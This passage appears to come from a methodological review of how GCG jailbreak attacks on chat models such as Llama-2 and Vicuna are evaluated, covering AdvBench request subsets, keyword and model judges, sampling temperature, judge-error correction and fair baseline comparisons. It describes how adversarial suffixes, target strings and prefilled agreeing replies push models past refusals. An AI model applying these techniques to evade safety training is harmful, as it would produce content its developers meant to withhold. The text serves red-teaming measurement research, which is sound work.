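Zou and colleagues released their code as llm-attacks. Gray Swan AI, which says members of its founding team helped introduce GCG, later released nanoGCG, a faster and simpler version. It is unclear how closely the two programs' results agree, because there seems to be no published test of both on the same AdvBench requests and the same Llama-2 model.

The best evidence comes from comparing nanoGCG with corrected versions of it. Beyer and colleagues based their reference program for the Llama-3.1 experiments on nanoGCG, but used a different template and a stricter filter. They also blocked some control tokens that the original had let through. These tokens mark turns or roles in the chat, and a search that uses them can produce attacks that a real attacker couldn't send through a chat interface.

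Experiments can also differ in number format. Model weights are usually 16-bit numbers, but researchers sometimes convert them to 8-bit numbers to save memory. This rounds the weights, so the model's probabilities change slightly and the search can take a different path. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit model's success rate was 6 points lower than in the run that differed only in number format, a gap of about one standard error. They describe the rate as 14% lower, but that compares it with a run that also used a different template, Hugging Face's.

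Rounding also affects the replies that a team scores. Programs often generate replies to many prompts at once, adding filler tokens so that all the prompts have the same length. *AdversariaLLM* compared replies generated this way with replies generated one at a time, with the model always picking the most probable token. With the standard Hugging Face function, Llama-2's replies matched for an average of only 23 tokens before diverging. *AdversariaLLM*'s own function raised this to 52 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, 19% of 256-token replies matched completely with the standard function and 71% with the new one. The new function did slightly worse on one model, Phi-3-mini.

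The paper does not report how many verdicts changed. The differences were larger than rounding alone should produce, which suggests a problem in how the standard function handles prompts of different lengths. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same result on another machine, because hardware and batch size can change the arithmetic.

### Why one suffix sometimes beats a hundred

Zou and colleagues found that universal GCG did better than individual GCG, and so did Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, who used different models, settings and code. Adding requests one at a time can't be essential to this advantage, because Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used all 25 from the start. Early stopping can't be essential either, because Zou and colleagues ran their individual searches for a fixed 500 steps.

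Dotsinski and Eustratiadis spent roughly 17 to 33 times as much computation on each universal GCG suffix as on each individual one. A universal suffix took 4 to 6 hours of A100 time, while the 100 individual searches took 18 to 24 hours per model, or 11 to 14 minutes each. The universal search still considers 512 candidates per step, but it tests each one on 25 requests, which gives a better idea of whether a candidate makes the model agree in general or only fits the wording of one target.

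That is close to the "overfitting" that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggested but did not test. One could test it by counting how many replies to the suffixes that reached a low loss but failed began with the target before turning into a refusal.

But it is not clear that universal suffixes are generally better. Four papers allow the comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Source | Individual | Universal | Universal suffix scored on |
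|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 56% | 84% | 100 unseen requests |
| Liao and Sun, lowest-loss suffix | 20% | 23% | 30 requests |
| Li and colleagues, smaller search | 38% | 26.7% | 510 unseen requests, average of ten runs |
| Paulus and colleagues | 23.7% | 1.0% | unseen requests |

Only the original paper, by Zou and colleagues, shows a large advantage for universal suffixes. Li and colleagues have the best data because they averaged ten universal runs, and their universal rate was 11 points below their individual rate. Their best universal run reached 55.8%, so if they had done only that run, they would have found that universal suffixes did better. Zou and colleagues scored only one suffix, so they could have had similar luck.

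The 2026 result is also weaker than it looks. On Gemma and Llama-3.1, GCG succeeded about as often as the plain request in both settings. On Llama-3.1, the best universal attack in the paper worked on 71% of requests and beat universal GCG by up to 64 points, which puts GCG at about 7%. Any large advantage for universal GCG must therefore come from Qwen, where it again depends on a single suffix.

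A bug in the code can also put results in an unexpected order. When Zhu and colleagues attacked Llama-2 with their own method, suffixes optimised on several requests did worse on unseen requests than suffixes optimised on one. They found this counterintuitive and suspected a problem in their implementation.

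## Checking which requests were tested and how success was judged

Two teams using the same code, settings and stopping rules can still report different success rates if they test different requests or judge the replies differently. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, changing only the judge moved GCG's success rate by 3 percentage points in one paper and by 30 in another.

### Which AdvBench requests

Papers use AdvBench in at least five ways. Zou and colleagues used the first 100 requests in the file for their individual rate, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis did the same in most experiments. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, drew 100 at random. Guo and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues used 50 selected to limit repetition. Liu and colleagues used all 520, as did Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (a different team from the Li and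 colleagues who ran universal GCG ten times). Paulus and colleagues split the file into 312 requests for training, 104 for validation and 104 for testing, so their held-out universal rate of 1.0% represents one success among 104 requests.

By Golchin and Wetter's measure, over 45% of AdvBench requests are near-copies of others, so the choice of subset probably affects the average success rate less than it affects how much weight that average deserves. Even the selected lists contain some repetition. Of the 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues print, three are about breaking into government databases, three about explosive devices and four about fake news.

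The next table shows how many unrelated requests each subset is equivalent to, based on the earlier formula for related requests. As before, ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group.

| Requests tested | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 selected | 48 | 44 | 39 |
| 100 at random | 87 | 69 | 52 |
| 312 for training | 211 | 128 | 81 |
| all 520 | 289 | 153 | 90 |

The last three rows assume equal groups of about nine in the full file, and unequal groups would lower the values further. At a ρ of 0.3, testing all 520 requests takes 5.2 times as much computation as testing 100 but provides only 2.2 times as much information.

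Near-duplicates also make held-out requests similar to the training requests. If the file were in random order, about a third of the requests outside the first 25 would have the same meaning as at least one of those 25. In a random 60/20/20 split, almost every test request would have a near-duplicate in the training set. A held-out rate on AdvBench therefore partly measures whether a suffix still works when a training request is reworded.

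Switching to another benchmark can raise or lower the success rate, depending on the judge. Li, Fung and colleagues ran nanoGCG on AdvBench and on 320 text requests from HarmBench. On all four models they tested, the attack's success rate was higher on HarmBench when judged by keywords but lower when judged by a model. On Llama-2, the keyword rate rose from 55% to 58%, while the model-judged rate fell from 37.5% to 26%. One possible reason is that HarmBench also asks for copyrighted text, which a small model may fail to reproduce even when it doesn't refuse. Readers can't convert a HarmBench rate into an AdvBench rate without knowing which judge was used.

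### What a refusal list catches and misses

Zhu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both say they use the keyword judge of Zou and colleagues, but their phrase lists differ. Zhu and colleagues check whether a reply starts with one of 13 phrases, including the very general "As a" and "As an". Wang and colleagues look for 25 phrases in the first few words of a reply, including "however" and "hello!".

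Suppose developers had trained a model to refuse to explain how to fold a paper boat. The two lists would score these invented replies as follows.

| Reply | Does it answer? | 13 phrases | 25 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is how to fold a paper boat. Boats have crossed rivers for thousands of years, and the first were hollow logs." | no | success | success |
| "I apologize, but I should not explain this. Fold the sheet in half, turn down the top corners, fold up both edges and pull the sides apart." | yes | failure | failure |
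| "As a first step, fold the sheet in half. Then turn down the top corners." | yes | failure | success |
| "I am unable to discuss paper boats." | no | success | failure |

Both lists wrongly count the off-topic reply as a success and the apology followed by instructions as a failure. They disagree about the other two replies, where the result depends only on which phrases each list includes.

Li, Fung and colleagues search the whole reply and count general words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" as signs of refusal. Their rule catches refusals that come late, but it also counts a full answer as a refusal if it ends with a legal warning.

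Mazeika and colleagues tested several judges on three kinds of reply that are hard to classify. For the first, they had a model without safety training refuse and then comply. The second was a random harmless paragraph, and the third was an answer to a different harmful request.

| Judge | Refuses, then complies | Harmless paragraph | Answers another request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 45% correct | 28% correct | 35% correct |
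| GPT-4 | 89% | 100% | 79% |
| HarmBench's judge | 96% | 98% | 93% |

The keyword rule counted 72% of the harmless paragraphs as successful attacks. This matters for GCG because its gibberish suffixes can make a model ramble, and the rule may count that rambling as a success.

### How far keywords overstate success

Mazeika and colleagues also compared judges with human labels on 600 replies from many attacks and models. The keyword rule matched the labels on 70% of the replies, GPT-4 on 88% and HarmBench's own judge on 93%. Because they had picked the replies so that their own judge rated about half as successes, a judge that called every reply a success would have scored around 50%.

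Zhu and colleagues built a different set of 600 replies. They attached each of ten universal suffixes, made with their own attack on Vicuna-7B, to 20 unseen AdvBench requests and collected replies from Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two authors labelled every reply and gave doubtful ones half a point. The "detailed" GPT-4 judge in the table was given the request, the reply and a worked example. The "short" one was given only the reply and classified it as harmful or not.

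| Model attacked | Human labels | Keywords | GPT-4, detailed | GPT-4, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85.8% | 97.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.8% | 73.0% | 58.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% | 1.0% |

Zhu and colleagues write that keyword matching overstated success by 10, 15 and 9 points. Those gaps are relative to the detailed GPT-4 judge; relative to the human labels, they are 11, 16 and 13 points.

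The keyword rule's error rates can be calculated from the accuracy scores they published. If doubtful replies are counted as failures, the rule mislabelled failed attacks as successes in 34 of 40 cases on Vicuna (85%), 39 of 93 on GPT-3.5 (42%) and 31 of 184 on GPT-4 (17%). It missed no clear successes. The same keyword list therefore had very different error rates across models, even though the attack and the requests were the same. The suffixes in these tests were readable text, so the error rates may differ again for replies to GCG's gibberish suffixes.

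Wang and colleagues scored GCG itself with both kinds of judge. They ran 500 steps on each of their 100 requests and had the model always pick the most probable token. They told GPT-4 to count clear attempts at the behavior as successes.

| Model | Keywords | GPT-4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51% | 48% | 3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50% | 42% | 8 |
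| Gemma-2B | 93% | 73% | 20 |
| Gemma-7B | 90% | 63% | 27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95% | 94% | 1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 93% | 83% | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 98% | 2 |

They attribute the gaps to incomplete answers and to responses that start by agreeing but then refuse. The gap for a given model also changes with the test setup. When they gave the Llama models Llama 2's old system prompt and ran 1,000 steps, the gap on Llama-3-8B grew from 8 points to 32 (67% by keywords, 35% by GPT-4). On Llama-2-7B it was 5 points, far below the 22 that Guo and colleagues found when they used the keyword test to decide when to stop each search.

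Li, Fung and colleagues got much lower model-judged rates. They ran nanoGCG on all 520 requests, sampled one reply to each, and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both classified the reply as harmful.

| Model | Keywords | Both model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 55.4% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 48.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.4% | 8.5% |

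Vicuna looks far easier to attack than Llama-2 when success is judged by keywords, as it does in every earlier comparison, but harder according to the two judges. Some of Vicuna's replies show why. For example, the keyword check counted one reply as a success although it only repeated a meaningless syllable for 256 tokens. Other keyword successes across the experiments were stories, off-topic lists and refusals in Chinese.

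The keyword test made errors in both directions. Over both benchmarks, about 1,840 replies to nanoGCG passed the test, but both judges labeled 1,072 of them (58%) safe. Both judges labeled about 750 replies harmful, and the keyword test had rejected 267 of those (36%), usually because they contained a warning or a legal term. The false failures partly offset the false successes in the total, so the keyword rate looks more accurate than the individual verdicts are.

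For GCG on Vicuna-7B, Wang and colleagues report a 98% success rate by model judge, while Li, Fung and colleagues report 29%. The first team used one judge and counted clear attempts as successes, while the second required two judges to agree that the reply was actually harmful. The second team also used different GCG code, a different Vicuna version and random sampling. We can't tell from the two papers how much each difference contributed, but the search can't explain the 52-point gap between keyword and judge scores in the second experiment, because both methods scored the same replies.

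### Model judges disagree with one another

When a paper reports using "a model judge" instead of keywords, readers still need to know which model, instructions and threshold it used. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the share of GPT-3.5's replies that GPT-4 judged successful fell from 58% to 45.5% when the instructions changed. The short instructions omitted the request, so GPT-4 could not detect replies that answered a different question. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used judges differed by up to 25% on some attacks.

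In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored GCG's results on 50 AdvBench requests using keywords and two model-based judges. One judge was a classifier from earlier work by Huang and colleagues, trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies. The other was Qwen3-30B, which followed StrongREJECT's written instructions. It first labeled each reply as a refusal or not, then rated how specific and how convincing the reply was, each from 1 to 5. A reply counted as a success if it wasn't a refusal and its two ratings added up to at least 7.

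| Model | Keywords | Preference classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

On Llama-2, the classifier counted 2 successes and Qwen3-30B counted 9. The 4% success rate is probably low more because the classifier misses successful attacks than because Llama-2 resists them. Zhu and colleagues had tested a classifier from the same work by Huang and colleagues, and it put the success rate for Vicuna's replies at 5.5%, while people put it at 85.8%.

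Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored 0% with the classifier on all three models and 37% on average with Qwen3-30B. Translated requests scored 63% with the classifier and 3% with Qwen3-30B. Switching judges therefore changes how the attacks rank. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy in this role against human labels, so its 18% for GCG on Llama-2 can't be taken as the true rate either.

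### Reply length and sampling temperature

Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length can change a success rate based on keywords by up to 30%, but this applies only to rules that search the whole reply. A rule that checks only the opening words gives the same result at any length, but it misses all late refusals. A whole-reply rule misses them only if the reply is cut off before the refusal appears. Because length can affect the rate, HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens, by which point the rate has largely settled.

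The limit on response length also affects verdicts from model judges. A short limit can lower the success rate by cutting off an answer before it contains enough to count as a success, or raise it by cutting off a refusal that would have come after the model began by agreeing.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token *i* a probability of $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

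$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one. Wang and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 0. Li, Fung and colleagues used 0.7, Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8 for Llama-2 and Vicuna, and Zhu and colleagues used 1.0.

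Suppose that after a suffix, the model starts its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with probability 0.4, and that this first word determines whether the attack works. The attack always works at temperature 0, works 64% of the time at 0.7, and works 60% of the time at 1.0. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would never work at temperature 0 but would work 36% of the time at 0.7. Sampling can raise or lower the success rate compared with temperature 0, depending on whether most suffixes give "Sure" a probability just below or just above 0.5.

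Drawing several replies per request also gives a weak judge more chances to err. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2 the same 50 requests with no attack. With one reply per request, no reply counted as a success under any of the three judges. With 100 replies per request at a temperature of 0.8, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%.

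Even a low pass rate per reply could produce the keyword figure. If about 4% of all replies happened to contain none of the listed phrases, then with 100 tries per request, all 50 requests would count as successes about half the time. Some of the replies that passed were incoherent and repeated words from the request.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true success rate. Let $f$ be the false-success rate, the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. Let $g$ be the false-failure rate, the share of successful attacks that it counts as failures. If the true success rate is $\pi$, the observed rate $q$ is made up of the real successes that the judge accepts and the failures that it accepts by mistake:

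$$q = \pi(1-g) + (1-\pi)f$$

Nguyen and colleagues give this equation in a slightly different notation. Solving it for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - g}$$

For example, the observed rate might be 45%, close to the keyword rate that Liu and colleagues reported for Llama-2. If the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, the true rate is (0.45 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.25 / 0.70, or about 36%. In 1,000 requests, that would be about 357 real successes and 643 failures. The judge would accept about 321 of the successes and 129 of the failures, which gives the observed total of 450.

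The answer depends heavily on the assumed errors.

| False-success rate | No false failures | 10% false failures | 20% false failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| 20% | 31% | 36% | 42% |
| 30% | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| 40% | 8% | 10% | 13% |

In this table, an observed success rate of 45% could mean a true success rate anywhere from 8% to 56%. A judge's total can be nearly right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. For example, when both error rates are 10%, the judge misclassifies one reply in ten, but the true rate is 44%, close to the observed 45%.

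Measured error rates narrow the range only if they come from comparable replies. Correcting the 45% with Zhu and colleagues' keyword error rates gives 34% if we use their rates for GPT-4 and 5% if we use those for GPT-3.5. Their rates for Vicuna give a negative success rate, which is impossible, because a judge that accepts 85% of failures could not have produced an observed rate as low as 45%. The nanoGCG results from Li, Fung and colleagues also give a negative rate if replies on which the two judges disagreed count as failures, since keywords then accepted 52% of failures and rejected 36% of successes.

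The correction also increases the uncertainty. With 520 requests, the observed 45% has a standard error of 2.2 points, and dividing by 0.70 raises that to 3.1. If a team had estimated the 20% and 10% error rates by labelling 100 failed and 100 successful replies by hand, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 46%.

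## Comparing a new attack with a GCG baseline

Most papers that report a GCG rate do so to show that another attack does better. Because Dotsinski and Eustratiadis got such low rates for GCG, they asked readers to treat the gaps between it and their own attacks as "relative to our baseline rather than as absolute statements about GCG's ceiling". This caveat is right, since a weak baseline doesn't show how well GCG can do. The gaps also don't show that the new attacks would keep their lead over a stronger GCG, though readers may take "relative" to imply this. That conclusion would follow only if whatever lowered GCG's rate had lowered the new attacks' rates too.

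In one of the paper's two comparisons, a ten-token suffix, a patience rule or an over-long shortlist may have weakened GCG but could not have weakened the other attack. That attack, which has the largest lead over GCG (up to 82 percentage points), writes an agreeing opening directly into the model's reply and involves no search. Any percentage points that a better search adds to GCG's rate would therefore shrink the gap by the same amount. A better search might add many. On Llama-3.1-8B, individual GCG did about as well as the plain request, which the model refused over 93% of the time. Beyer and colleagues got between 47% and 85% with GCG on that model, though they used HarmBench's requests and counted a success at any step.

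The other comparison is between four universal attacks that share one search program and one set of settings. A fault in the program could plausibly lower the success rates of all four, so their relative success rates are more likely to be reliable here.

### Testing the advice on Llama-2

If the advice works in general, the gap between two attacks' success rates should stay roughly the same when a different team runs both. Percentage points are a poor measure of this gap, because an attack cannot lead by 30 points when its rival is already at 90%. Odds, the number of successes per failure, avoid this problem. If GCG succeeds 90% of the time and the other attack 60%, their odds are 9 and 1.5, so the ratio is 6. A ratio above 1 means that GCG did better.

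Two different methods are called AutoDAN. Guo and colleagues call them AutoDAN-Zhu, which uses gradients to build a readable suffix, and AutoDAN-Liu, which uses a genetic algorithm. Other teams have compared both with GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, running a separate attack for each request.

| Rival attack | Who ran both | Judge | GCG | Rival | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Zhu | Guo and colleagues | keywords | 90% | 92% | 0.8 |
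| AutoDAN-Zhu | Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 | 68% | 68% | 1.0 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | Paulus and colleagues | keywords | 23.7% | 20.9% | 1.2 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | Liu and colleagues | keywords | 45.4% | 60.8% | 0.5 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | Guo and colleagues | keywords | 90% | 60% | 6.0 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | Liu and colleagues | GPT model | 43.1% | 65.6% | 0.4 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 | 68% | 66% | 1.1 |

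The results for AutoDAN-Zhu support the advice. Its keyword rate differs by 71 points between the two papers and GCG's by 66, but within each paper the two attacks are within three points of each other. This makes sense because both attacks use gradients to make the same kind of target string more likely, so a wrong template or a missing token in the target would hurt both.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Guo and colleagues tested only 50 requests, so although both attacks scored 68%, a true difference of 15 points in either direction would not be surprising. The Llama-2 results from Zhu and colleagues add little, because their GCG rate comes from one success in three runs.

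AutoDAN-Liu is a counterexample to this advice. It beats GCG by 15 points in its own paper but loses by 30 in Guo and colleagues' paper, and both papers use keyword judges. Chance in which requests were chosen can't explain the reversal, since the 95% intervals are roughly 9 to 21 points for AutoDAN-Liu's lead and 13 to 45 for GCG's. Only GCG's rate differed between the papers, but a reader who relied on the first comparison would have predicted the wrong winner in the second.

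The stopping rule may be one reason for the reversal. Liu and colleagues' genetic algorithm stops once the reply contains no listed refusal phrase, but they say only that their GCG baseline ran for 1,000 steps under the official settings. Guo and colleagues gave GCG a keyword-based stopping rule too. If Liu and colleagues' GCG had none, their comparison gave the new attack an advantage unrelated to its genetic algorithm. But the reversal is much weaker under the GPT judges, where GCG leads by one request in 50 in Guo and colleagues' results.

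AutoDAN-Zhu's success rate isn't always close to GCG's either. Zhu and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues both tested universal suffixes on Vicuna-7B, using unseen requests and keyword judges. Zhu and colleagues reported 96.4% for GCG and 88.0% for AutoDAN-Zhu, while Paulus and colleagues reported 36.7% for GCG and 63.2% for AutoDAN-Zhu. Zhu and colleagues optimised each suffix on 25 requests and Paulus and colleagues on a training split of 312, and the larger set may have hurt GCG more than AutoDAN-Zhu. Each average also covers only three or five suffixes, so some of the reversal may be due to chance.

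The advice therefore works best when the two attacks share most of their components and differ in one. Even then, it works only if a shared component lowered the baseline's success rate.

### How a judge can reverse the order

Paulus and colleagues rescored their universal attacks with StrongREJECT, the GPT-4 judge that gives partial credit, and reported that the methods ranked in the same order. But in their results for Mistral-7B, whether the ranking stays the same depends on the number of attempts.

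| Attack on Mistral-7B | One attempt, keywords | One attempt, StrongREJECT | Ten attempts, keywords | Ten attempts, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 54.3% | 35.1% | 96.1% | 85.5% |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 51.9% | 23.4% | 86.5% | 71.3% |
| GCG | 46.2% | 41.4% | 99.0% | 89.3% |

The order is the same under both judges with ten attempts, but with one attempt, switching judges moves GCG from last to first. On Vicuna-7B, the order is the same under both judges for one and ten attempts, so their statement is true of three of the four comparisons. The exception matters because most GCG papers report a one-attempt rate.

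When StrongREJECT replaced the keyword rule, success rates fell by 5 points for GCG, 19 for AdvPrompter and 29 for AutoDAN-Zhu. Readable suffixes may lose more because they can change the request. In an example from Paulus and colleagues, the added words turned a harmful request into a question about prevention, and the keyword rule counted the harmless answer as a success. They also note that StrongREJECT gives about half credit to answers written as stories, and AutoDAN-Zhu's suffixes often ask for fiction.

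GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B even rose, from 36.7% with keyword matching to 46.0% with StrongREJECT. If both judges scored the same replies, at least 9 percentage points of the 46.0% came from replies that the keyword rule had counted as failures.

The algebra for judge errors shows when an order is safe. As before, let $f$ be the share of failures that the judge accepts and $g$ the share of successes that it rejects. If these are the same for both attacks, the observed gap is

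$$q_1 - q_2 = (1 - f - g)(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the true rates. Errors shrink the gap but can't reverse it, provided that $f + g$ is below 1. If the error rates differ between the attacks, this protection disappears. Suppose a new attack truly succeeds on 40% of requests and GCG on 30%. The judge rejects no real successes, but it accepts 10% of the new attack's failures and 40% of GCG's. The observed rates are then 46% for the new attack and 58% for GCG.

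A judge can be equally accurate on both sets of replies and still bias the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports average rates of 46% and 60% because its mistakes on the second model are mostly false successes. The same arithmetic applies to two attacks on one model. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes draw more off-topic replies that judges wrongly count as successes, which would inflate GCG's reported rate. On Mistral, however, the keyword rule seems to have inflated the rates of competing attacks with readable prompts more than GCG's, so the direction of the error is hard to guess without checking.

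### Giving the baseline the new attack's target

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's strongest universal attack optimises a suffix placed at the start of the model's reply. Their early attempts used the standard target, "Sure, here's", and failed. The attack worked once they changed the target to a full stop followed by "Here is". The baseline, RollingGCG, kept the standard target. Since the two attacks differed in both suffix position and target string, either difference could explain the gap in their results.

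The accidental RollingGCG run with the new target helps separate the effect of the target from the effect of the suffix position. According to the paper's main text, RollingGCG then matched or nearly matched the new attack on Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the new attack kept a clear lead only on Qwen3-8B. By that account, most of the new attack's lead on Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B came from the target rather than the suffix position.

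The appendix contradicts this for Llama, where it describes the new target as having almost no effect. With the standard target, RollingGCG was roughly 64 points behind the new attack on that model, so it could have caught up only if the new target made a large difference.

The correction removed most of the gap on Gemma and Qwen, and the appendix and main text conflict only on whether it did so on Llama. On Gemma, RollingGCG with the new target tied for the best result of any attack in the paper. Although luck may explain much of the rise from 1% to 57% on Qwen, that rise closed more than half of the gap, since the new attack scored below 98% there.

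Researchers should test the parts of a new attack separately. If a team has improved the target string, the stopping rule and the search, it should run GCG with the new target string and stopping rule, and attribute only the remaining difference in success rate to the search.

### Equal computation

The same paper shows how much the choice of baseline affects the computation on each side of the comparison. These are the hours needed to find one universal suffix on an A100 or the equivalent.

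| Attack | Place of the suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | user's message | 4 | 16 |
| SockpuppetGCG | model's reply | 5 | 22 |
| RollingGCG | user's message | 42 | 116 |
| RollingSockpuppetGCG | model's reply | 45 | 119 |

The new attack's reported lead of up to 64 points on Llama is over universal GCG, which ran for 4 hours while the new attack ran for 45. RollingGCG is the fairer baseline because it used almost as much computation as the new attack. It did no better than ordinary GCG on Llama, which suggests that computation alone doesn't explain the lead.

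In the 45 hours it takes to lengthen the suffix step by step, a team could instead run eleven ordinary GCG searches and keep the suffix that worked best on the training requests. Among Li and colleagues' ten universal suffixes for Llama-2, the best worked on about twice as many requests as the average one. They identified the best suffix by its test results, so choosing by training results would gain somewhat less, though it could still gain a lot.

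Comparing only success rates can also hide a new attack's advantage if it needs much less computation than GCG. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2, GPT-4 judged COLD-Attack successful on 66% of requests and GCG on 68%, but COLD-Attack took 15 minutes per request on a V100, while GCG took 235.

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. Zhu and colleagues designed their comparison carefully, giving every method 500 steps and batches of 512 candidates and choosing each method's final suffix by its success on the training requests. But AutoDAN-Zhu takes 50% longer than GCG per request, according to Guo and colleagues' timings.

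Whether an attack that needs training uses less GPU time than GCG depends on how many requests the attacker has. Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter for about 16 hours on two A100s, after which it wrote a suffix in a second or two. A GCG search took them about 20 minutes. If each search used one GPU, the training took as much GPU time as roughly 95 searches. AdvPrompter would then use more GPU time than GCG for 20 requests and far less for 1,000.

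### Equal tuning

Two attacks can have the same computing budget but get different amounts of tuning. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis gave all four universal attacks the same settings, but they revised their own attack over several rounds. When it failed at first, they tried to make its suffixes more readable, found the balance too hard to set, and then changed the target. They did no similar work on GCG until the accidental run. Paulus and colleagues took the settings for GCG and AutoDAN-Zhu from the original papers where they could, but for AdvPrompter they set the weight on readability to 150 for Llama-2 and 100 for the other models.

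Using the published settings for GCG is a reasonable default, but they came from work with other models and code, while the new attack's settings fit the current experiment.

A team is likely to check its own attack more thoroughly than the GCG baseline. The team will look for a bug if its own attack scores 7%, but if GCG scores 7%, the team has a large improvement to report and little reason to investigate. It can therefore weaken the baseline unintentionally by stopping its checks sooner.

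Reporting the best of several versions of an attack also raises its score by luck alone. Suppose a team makes five versions of its attack, none better than GCG, tests each with one universal suffix and reports the best. If the standard deviation between suffixes is 18 points, the rough figure for Llama-2, the best of the five will score about 21 points above the average, a boost that a single GCG run doesn't get. In the individual setting, with 100 requests and a standard deviation of at most 5 points, the same practice adds up to 6 points. Choosing the version on a separate set of requests removes the boost from lucky requests. With universal suffixes, the team must also search for a new suffix with the chosen version, because a lucky suffix keeps its advantage on new requests.

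Tuning both attacks equally would mean trying the same number of versions of each, choosing among them on the same tuning requests, and working equally hard to find out why a score is low. A quick way to check the baseline is to first reproduce a published GCG rate on a hard model such as Llama-2, not only on Vicuna.

### What makes a comparison valid

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two rates: *conceptual coherence*, which means that the underlying probabilities are comparable, and *measurement validity*, which means that the reported rates measure those probabilities accurately. In their medical analogy, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

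Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG. Their attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. They generated eight replies with each of 49 configurations, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392. For GCG, they used one reply, generated with the suffix from step 500. The 89% is an estimate of the chance that at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 31% is an estimate of the chance that a single reply does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer match would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps worked.

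To measure the effect of the sampling configurations, they reran the attack on Llama-2 with 100 requests and 49 replies per configuration. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% in almost every configuration and changed only at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero on others, and over 49 attempts even a small chance makes at least one success likely. The gain came from combining varied replies with many attempts, not from finding a configuration in which the model was generally weaker.

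Repeated sampling of the plain request is therefore also a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks. With 50 replies per request at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, under a different judge, and most had scored below 60%. Many of the 160 requests were barely harmful, so the 83% may not carry over to AdvBench. Even so, an attack that gets many attempts should have to beat the plain request sampled the same number of times.

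Their definition of the underlying probability includes the attacker's constraints and resources, so computation belongs to the first condition. Tuning does too, if the claim is about the methods and not about two particular programs. For the claim that a new attack beats GCG on a given model, the conditions come to this:

- Both rates use the same model, prompt format and requests, the same setting (individual or universal), and the same number of attempts.
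- Both attacks have the same budget in processor time, including any training and restarts, or the claim states the difference.
- GCG gets every improvement that is not part of the new idea, and as much tuning as the new attack.
- Someone has measured the judge's errors on replies to each attack separately.
- The gap is larger than chance differences between requests and, for universal attacks, between suffixes.

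Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure for both attacks is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. One attack may need a longer suffix than the other, so forcing both to use ten tokens could handicap it. Leaving Llama-2's blank first token out of the target for both attacks also keeps the settings identical, but it would probably lower GCG's success rate far more than that of an attack that starts from human-written prompts.

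## Reading a low GCG figure as evidence about a model or defence

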